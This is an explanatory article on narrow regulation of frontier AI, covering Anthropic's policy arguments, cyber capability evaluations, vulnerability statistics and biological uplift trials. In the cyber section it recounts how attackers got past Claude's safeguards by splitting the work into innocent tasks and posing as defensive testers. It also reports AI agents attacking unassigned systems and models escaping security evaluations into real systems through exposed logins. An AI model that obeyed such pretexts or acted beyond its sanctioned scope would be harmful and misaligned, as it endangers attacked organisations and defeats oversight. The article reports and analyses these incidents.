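# Narrow government rules for frontier AI with dangerous cyber, biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear capabilities

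## What "surgical" regulation of AI means

"Surgical" regulation of artificial intelligence means government rules that target only the few AI models able to help someone carry out a severe cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude models, used the word for such rules in October 2024, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used it since. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) sorts the harms that concern lawmakers into six categories: disinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, psychological harm and security threats. Surgical rules address only the most serious security threats.

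### Frontier models and their misuse

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws define frontier models differently, but they all require generality. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines the wider class of "foundation models" as models trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. For example, the same model can plan a family's holiday and correct a company's software.

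Generality also makes misuse easier, because anyone can ask a general-purpose model for help with a harmful project. The model can do much more than look up information. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon over several weeks, much as technical support guides a customer through a repair, suggesting something else each time a step fails. He argues that the skill and the motive for such an attack seldom occur in the same person, and that a model that patiently supplied the expertise would remove this protection.

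A model's uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with other available tools alone. To use baking as a harmless example, if 40 of 100 novices produce a decent loaf using a cookbook and a search engine, and 60 of 100 do so when they also have the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. A model that only repeats the first page of search results gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

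Much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning that it has both harmful and legitimate uses. Instructions for opening a jammed lock help both a locked-out tenant and a burglar, so banning them would also deny the tenant help. Developers therefore rely on safeguards, which stop users from obtaining a dangerous capability that the model has. For example, a school might filter a homework assistant so that it explains an essay question but refuses to write the essay. The underlying model can still write the essay, so anyone who gets around the filter can obtain it.

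Safeguards like these depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. A translator can then run the model offline for years and retrain it on legal documents, and the developer can't withdraw the model or keep a filter in place.

### The October 2024 argument

Anthropic set out its own approach in *The case for targeted regulation*, just after the failure of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks that the company had liked overall but thought imperfect. The paper opens with evidence of rapid AI progress. On SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems, the best score cited rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 49% a year later. On the hardest section of GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, scores rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in under a year;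 human experts scored 81.2%. Anthropic reasoned that the same general skills would also help attackers, and urged governments to act within eighteen months.

Those scores measure skill, though, and the danger was inferred from it. Anthropic conceded that for CBRN weapons the uplift over existing software and internet tools was "still relatively small", though growing rapidly. It wanted laws in place before the harm occurred, partly because it feared that if governments waited, they would legislate in a hurry and get rules that hampered progress without preventing much harm.

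The template for the law was Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework in which the company commits itself to "if-then" rules. If tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability), the company must strengthen its safeguards and security. A model below the threshold does not need these extra measures. Anthropic called such policies a prototype for regulation and drew three principles from its experience with them.

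Anthropic put transparency first because outsiders had no way to check whether a company followed its own policy. Developers would have to publish their thresholds, the safeguards attached to them and risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and there would be some way to verify these statements. But a company could publish a very weak policy and follow it, so Anthropic also wanted incentives for better safety and security practices. It acknowledged that it was unsure how to create them. Regulators might list the threats that every policy must address, set a standard for the policies, or compare them and hold companies with weaker ones to account.

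Anthropic's remaining principle was simplicity and focus. It asked for rules "as surgical as possible", meaning that they should be easy to understand and impose no burden unrelated to the catastrophic risks at issue. It worried that the public could come to associate necessary rules with illogical ones, which would harm efforts to prevent those risks.

So "surgical" described how burdensome a rule should be as much as what it should target. Although many people would think it more precise to regulate only dangerous *uses*, Anthropic wanted governments to regulate models, because companies sell chatbots as general products and nobody can list every use in advance. The underlying model also takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips to build, so regulators can find it. But a rule on a model affects all its harmless users too. Anthropic answered that quick tests would clear models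 incapable of catastrophe without further delay. That helps users of weaker models but does little for harmless users, such as pharmacologists, who are waiting for a model that failed the tests.

### From disclosure to binding rules

For more than a year afterwards, Anthropic focused on disclosure. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called for the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests. It argued against rigid government standards on the grounds that evaluation methods go out of date within months. Anthropic supported the transparency laws passed by California, New York and later Illinois.

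Amodei explained his case for restraint most fully in a January 2026 essay, which included "Intervene as surgically as possible" among its ground rules for dealing with AI risk. He argued that a company bears the cost of its own voluntary precautions, while a law coerces people who doubt the danger, and he acknowledged that they might be right. He also argued that regulations can backfire, especially when the technology is changing quickly. He wanted limited rules for the time being, and stronger ones only if stronger evidence of concrete danger emerged.

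The essay also gave a reason to doubt that voluntary precautions would last. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons, and on some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. A competitor could save that money by turning off its own classifiers, and no law prohibited this.

Five months later, Amodei concluded that the evidence now existed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he defended the earlier caution on the grounds that in 2023 and 2024 people could foresee that AI might become dangerous, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He argued that a law written then would probably have missed the main risks while creating pointless paperwork. He cited Anthropic's experience with its own policy, in which trivial items on a fixed list of requirements could take up 95% of the compliance effort.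 Disclosure was meant to provide the knowledge needed to write a better-targeted law later.

Amodei changed his mind chiefly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its accompanying proposals, the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei now likened frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models, and the government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), described this as a call to go further than President Trump's executive order on AI.

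Amodei confined the blocking power to four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. His evidence does not support all four equally. Mythos Preview provided direct evidence about cyberattack, but he wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". For those risks, he asks legislators to act partly on a forecast, which the disclosure phase was meant to spare them. Amodei argues that Congress can take years to act while models change in months. That is a reasonable argument about timing, but it cannot replace measurements. It also matters that the company supplying the evidence was also proposing the law.

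Other developers that favour rules for frontier AI do not necessarily support the same power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the outside evaluator has no such power under OpenAI's proposal, which was published eight days before Anthropic's.

### A working test

No statute defines "surgical", and Anthropic has used the word broadly. In June 2026 the company applied it to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to mean that Congress should override the states only on the exact functions a federal law covers. Judging whether a rule is surgical therefore requires assembling a test. The test below has five conditions, some from Anthropic's texts and others from Frazier (2026), *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, a commentary by a law scholar at the University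 of Texas for the legal publication Lawfare. Neither Anthropic nor Frazier lists all five.

1. The rule names its hazards. A duty to prevent "harm from AI" fails; a duty to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons passes. The names can change, and Anthropic's have. Its 2025 proposal required developers to address CBRN weapons and misbehaving models, with no mention of cyberattack. The June 2026 framework from Anthropic (2026) has cyberattack and biological weapons on its list but leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

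2. It covers few models. Frazier wants lawmakers to separate powerful AI from what he calls "Boring AI", the great majority of applications, and to leave the latter alone. He also reports that startups dispute whether exemptions based on revenue really spare them the cost of compliance, so a short list of covered companies does not settle the matter.

3. It acts on measured evidence. Heavier duties begin when tests show a dangerous ability, and a model that tests find harmless goes free. Amodei adds a condition that is easy to skip: the search for evidence must be honest enough to turn up a lack of danger.

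4. It limits official discretion. Among the options in Anthropic's framework is an agency that may act only on listed violations, never on its own view of the risk, and only by going to court. LawAI, a legal research institute, has made an independent case for settled procedure. It criticised an earlier government intervention against an AI company as improvised, doubtful in its legal basis and lacking due process.

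5. Legislators can reverse or update it. Frazier faults many state AI laws because they have no sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and because they collect too little data to show whether they work. Anthropic's framework has an annual review of which developers the rules cover. That is a weaker check, since the law stays in force if nobody acts on the review.

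The last two conditions are hard to meet together. If Congress writes the hazards and tests into the statute, officials have little room to abuse their power, but the law becomes outdated as quickly as the tests do. If an agency may rewrite them, the law can stay current, but the agency gains power. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for avoiding detailed technical standards. The act would instead license independent organisations to judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. This keeps the law flexible but moves much of the discretion to those organisations.

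A rule can also meet every condition and still be too weak to stop a dangerous model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft.

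Amodei's more recent proposals fit the test less well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities across the industry. He was alarmed by AI's growing role in building its successors, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) included speed limits among five principles for legislation. The principles still include testing for particular dangers, but a limit on the general pace of progress restrains harmless abilities along with harmful ones.

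Some critics object less to the content of these proposals than to what they see as a company choosing its own rules. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. On the right, Terry (2026) described Amodei in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* as asking Washington to impose his own regulations on every frontier company. Even Frazier, who admires the January essay, warns that Amodei has "significant skin in the game".

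Critics can point to the legislative record. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international measures up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones resembling existing industry practice became law. Amodei replies that one company's goodwill cannot bind its rivals. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies" as a complete solution, because the public could be at risk if even one company defected.

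## What AI can do in cyberattack and cyberdefence

Cyberattack is the only danger on Amodei's list that has been measured directly. An attack happens in stages, and a model can be much better at one stage than at another. The attacker first finds a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers never intended. The attacker then develops an exploit, code that uses the flaw, for instance to run the attacker's own commands on the machine. One machine is rarely the goal, so the attacker next moves through the network, gathering passwords and permissions. Finally, the attacker does the damage, such as stealing files, locking computers or stopping a production line. Many attackers skip the first two stages because they have a stolen password or because the victim never installed a fix released years ago.

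### Finding flaws and exploiting them

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it reported a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that the model exploited flaws it had found in operating systems and browsers, and combined several into a single attack. These flaws were zero-days, meaning that the software's makers didn't know about them and had had no time to fix them. Writing for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they worried less about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to turn them into working pieces of an attack and join those pieces from start to finish. That ability was a main reason why Anthropic held back a general release and gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing.

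All of this came from the company that built the model. The fullest outside check is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two months later by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It collected the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most measure how well a model writes exploits, and only one is explicitly about defence. ExploitGym, one of the tests on which Mythos Preview gained most, gives a model descriptions of 898 real flaws in a browser engine, the Linux kernel and other programs. The model must use each flaw to run code of its own choosing, with the standard protections switched off.

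On this index, Mythos Preview reached a score in April that the trend since early 2025 would have predicted for roughly November, about seven months later. The 90% confidence interval runs from three to thirteen months, so it is much clearer that the model was ahead of the trend than by how much. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and part to older tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

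The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is less alarmed and argues that the latest models' gains follow long-term trends. It cites a largely correct forecast that scores on the SWE-bench Verified programming test would rise from about 60% in early 2025 to 87% in early 2026. But the forecast covers ordinary programming and ends before Mythos Preview appeared, so it is weak evidence against a finding about exploits.

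The evidence on discovering flaws is weaker. Epoch found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which models still had room to improve, so it used counts of real flaws instead. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This increase may reflect a much better model, but it may also reflect more searching, which would find more flaws even with last year's tools. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, which could pay for much of that searching.

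Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that last year's tools were already good. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview also found only one low-severity flaw, and raised four false alarms, in curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced kinds of problems than earlier tools had.

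Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview may be comparable to an elite security researcher at finding software flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at this. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of how serious each flaw was. These advantages matter because people have to check what the model reports. They also depend partly on its skill with exploits, because writing a working exploit shows that the flaw is real.

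### Moving through a network

Most evidence on the later stages comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, puzzles that involve breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025. These puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must carry out many steps in order.

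One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The table gives AISI's results for complete attacks, including those in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which covers a newer version of Mythos Preview.

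| Reported | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
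| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The two spring ranges were easy targets in some respects. The model started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside them.

Zero Energy, the range in the last three rows, partly addresses that objection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to success, so the models had to find their own. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. There was still no security team watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI had also disabled the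 cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the model can do without them, and a customer of the public version would get less. Even so, it was a large advance in eight months. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called it "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install software fixes within hours.

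AISI also tracks the length of the tasks models can do, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could do 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is hard to know by how much, because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more and the two models solved nearly all of them.

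Results also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on the first two ranges, compared seven models released over eighteen months. Each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. An evaluator with a small budget could therefore judge a model safe even though it would be dangerous in the hands of an attacker with more to spend.

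No cyber range can measure the damage an attack would do. Cooling Tower comes closest because it involves industrial control systems, which run physical equipment, but the harm from a takeover depends on the victim's backups, its manual controls and how soon somebody notices.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got past Claude's safeguards by breaking the work into innocent-looking tasks and by telling Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, while people stepped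 in for a handful of decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's reports sometimes included passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

This was a real attack, and a model much weaker than Mythos Preview handled most of its stages. But the 80 to 90% figure is the model's share of the labour, which is different from uplift. A state intelligence service has skilled hackers of its own, and Anthropic's account, which rests on the company's own records, doesn't show how many of the thirty targets they would have broken into unaided. The most plausible gain is that a small team can attack more targets at once.

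A year later, AI-assisted attacks had spread to less exclusive groups. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen these attacks increase across several sectors since September. The attackers were running AI agents inside frameworks that security professionals had written to test their clients' security. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but that the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed. Many of the attackers used cheap open models or bought access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. A rule that covers only the newest frontier models would not affect the open models already in use.

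These reports do not show that attacks as a whole have increased. Earlier in November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in step with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). More attackers may be using AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway.

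Basic weaknesses also explain most of the incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of security evaluations and into real systems. Even an agent that can write a browser exploit often doesn't need one. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases the models used simple means such as exposed login details.

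### Flaws recorded, exploited and repaired

If AI had made new software flaws much easier to find and use, public records should show signs of it. Security researchers give each publicly recorded flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by November 13, 2026. CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who thinks AI-assisted searching drives most of what the company is seeing. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reported a full-year forecast that the count has since exceeded by about 50%.

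AI is not the only cause. There is also more software, and some open-source projects are getting their first serious security review. According to the Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability statistics, more organisations may also be issuing CVE numbers than before.

Attackers exploit very few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in those months. The share was down from 1.9% a year earlier, and in November it was still about 1.4%. It was no higher among flaws that AI had helped to find, where VulnCheck could confirm exploitation of 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%.

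The danger can grow even when the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady. If attackers exploit 1.4% of 50,000 flaws, they have 700 ways in; if they exploit 1.4% of 100,000, they have 1,400. The two counts used to calculate the share also cover different sets of flaws. In 2025 VulnCheck added 884 entries to its list of exploited flaws, but attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws published that year, which is fewer than 500. Most of the other entries were presumably older flaws that attackers had only recently begun to exploit, or that researchers had only recently caught them exploiting. The Zero Day Clock deliberately does not divide one count by the other.

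The list also doesn't record how much each flaw matters. OpenEMR is free health-record software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. More than 100 of its flaws received CVE numbers in November 2026. VulnCheck assigned many of those numbers and also set up decoy installations in seven countries. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that the first attacks arrived within 24 hours of the numbers being assigned. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws over 23 days, from twelve internet addresses. Those eight flaws would barely change a national percentage, and none of them appears on the US government's own list of exploited flaws, but clinics had about a day to update before the attacks began.

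Flaws also have to be repaired, and the best-known figures on this come from a critic. Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws on November 2. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity noted that the company had marked only 217 as fixed. Over the previous two months, the list had grown by nearly 12,000 flaws, while the number marked as fixed had risen by 15.

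Comparing the 217 repairs with all 37,966 candidates makes the record look worse than it is, because most candidates had not yet been checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, and that Anthropic's ledger marked 5,087 as disclosed. The 217 repairs are about 4% of those disclosed. By the end of the month, confirmed repairs had risen to 629, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the ledger covers only open-source projects, so it omits any vulnerabilities that Microsoft or Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products.

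The gap is still large, partly because reports take up the recipients' time. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers with other jobs. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanner as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine.

None of these counts measures harm directly. The low exploitation figures are evidence against the strong claim that the new discoveries have already set off a wave of attacks through previously unknown flaws. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to everyone in April, so the figures are much weaker evidence about what would have happened if it had. GPT-5.5 launched without catastrophe, but it is an imperfect stand-in because it was clearly worse at writing exploits. The counts also leave out intrusions that use stolen passwords, and the NCSC's warnings are mostly about weaknesses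 of that sort.

### What the evidence means for a rule

Defenders rely on the same abilities as attackers. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to look for weaknesses in a test version of their own research platform and found a cloud setting that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, claimed that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. A ban on models with these abilities would leave such flaws in place for others to find.

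Defenders use working exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, so a law that permitted finding flaws but prohibited writing exploits would hinder them too. Such confirmation reduces false alarms. Epoch found this reduction to be one of the clearest advantages of Mythos Preview's searching, and overworked maintainers badly need it.

The measurements are more useful for deciding when a rule should apply. Skill at finding vulnerabilities would be a poor trigger, because older and smaller models already have much of it and the rule would cover models well behind the frontier. Writing exploits and completing attacks on a cyber range distinguish the newest models much better, but tests of these skills go out of date quickly. A statute that had adopted The Last Ones as its test in the spring would already need amending, because no model had finished that range before April, and by December two models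 were beating a much harder one in every completed run.

Whether AI benefits defenders more than attackers depends on who gets a new ability first and what they do with the lead. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. A criminal loses little if an agent crashes the victim's server, while a hospital that lets an agent change its live systems could shut down its own wards. The lead is also short. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three new cyber ranges, a model whose weights were published in November matched what Anthropic's model could do in June. In July, AISI had estimated the usual delay at four to seven months.

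Individual flaws stay secret for even less time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's waiting period for publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027, because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. A rule that holds a dangerous model back for five months gives defenders that long to make repairs. At the end of November, about seven in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no confirmed fix.

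## What AI adds to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats

An attacker can copy and run a working software exploit in seconds, but someone with a correct written plan for a biological weapon still has to obtain the materials, do laboratory work that often fails even for professionals, produce enough of the agent and deliver it without ruining it. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, expected shortages of equipment, materials and tacit knowledge to hinder most people who tried to act on an AI model's ideas. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

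Experts disagree about how much protection this gives. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote in its system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that experts generally consider tacit knowledge important, but that some think its importance as a barrier may be overstated. The disagreement affects how to read the research on uplift, because most studies measure what people can write and very few measure what they can do in a laboratory.

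### Planning on paper

The first two prominent trials found little evidence that AI helps people prepare biological attacks. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the policy research organisation RAND, describes a trial in which teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. The chatbots made no measurable difference to how workable the plans were, though the researchers cautioned that the result was sensitive to who was in each team. The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a trial of GPT-4 with biology experts and students. The model gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

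In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) warned policymakers not to treat either result as settled. RAND had recruited only 15 groups of three. Both studies are nearly three years old and now mainly of historical interest, since newer models can do far more.

By 2025 models had become much better at answering questions about laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. For each one, the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and permission to look things up. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model of the time beat 94% of the experts, even on questions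 from their own specialities. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% on the test.

The test had stopped being useful as a warning long before that. Anthropic already considered it saturated in May 2025, because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had outscored the experts. Three months later, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two open-weight models, compared several models on 350 similar questions. All of them beat the human average of 40%. A rule that applied to any model that outscored the average virologist would therefore cover many models, including some that anyone can download. It would also measure the wrong thing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that scores among the best on the test, calls VCT a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

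Anthropic's own trial in 2025 tested a task closer to the real threat. The company hired outside participants in groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had either Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The Opus 4 group's average was about 2.5 times the control group's, but every participant still made critical errors.

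Anthropic's analysis had treated an uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable risk, and 5 times or more as significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out danger, and released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of filters and security measures. The caution was reasonable because the ratio was so imprecise. Anthropic put the uncertainty on each group's average at 13 percentage points either way, and if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift above 2.8 times.

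Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* similarly considered the ASL-3 decision largely justified, although it judged that developers' tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, largely because the tests could show so little either way. Other companies had published even less. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

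### Novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation Active Site. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on safe tasks that stand in for the skills needed to produce a virus.

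Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the core sequence of three tasks. With so few successes, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

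The models looked more helpful when the researchers measured partial progress. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. With models, 68.8% of people succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest that these models likely gave these users a modest benefit and were unlikely to have given them a very large one.

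Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without models became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

The trial provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and its tasks did not have to be combined into one project, so no participant attempted anything close to the whole job of making a weapon. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop these models, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over its design.

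### Experts and the newest models

In 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by giving people with doctorates in biology 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 kinds of error, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten people using Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the Mythos Preview group averaged more than twice the 1.8 errors that Anthropic had set as its threshold for notable ability.

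In June, five teams of three used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic attack on paper, and experts again found critical gaps in every plan. A defensive exercise gave Anthropic more cause for concern. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists each worked with someone skilled in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But no pair worked without the model, so the exercise didn't measure the time saved, and with only three pairs in each group, luck could easily explain the generalists' better results.

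Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. The lower one covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. Anthropic can't rule out that its recent models do this, so it applies the matching safeguards to them. The higher one concerns new weapons. In April, this threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups, and Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading many models already did. By June, Anthropic had reworded it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. It judged that Mythos 5 did not meet the reworded threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

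The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic accepted in its August risk report that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, but found them below its new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better. But the company changed the standard just as its models were approaching the old one, which shows how much such a finding depends on who writes the threshold.

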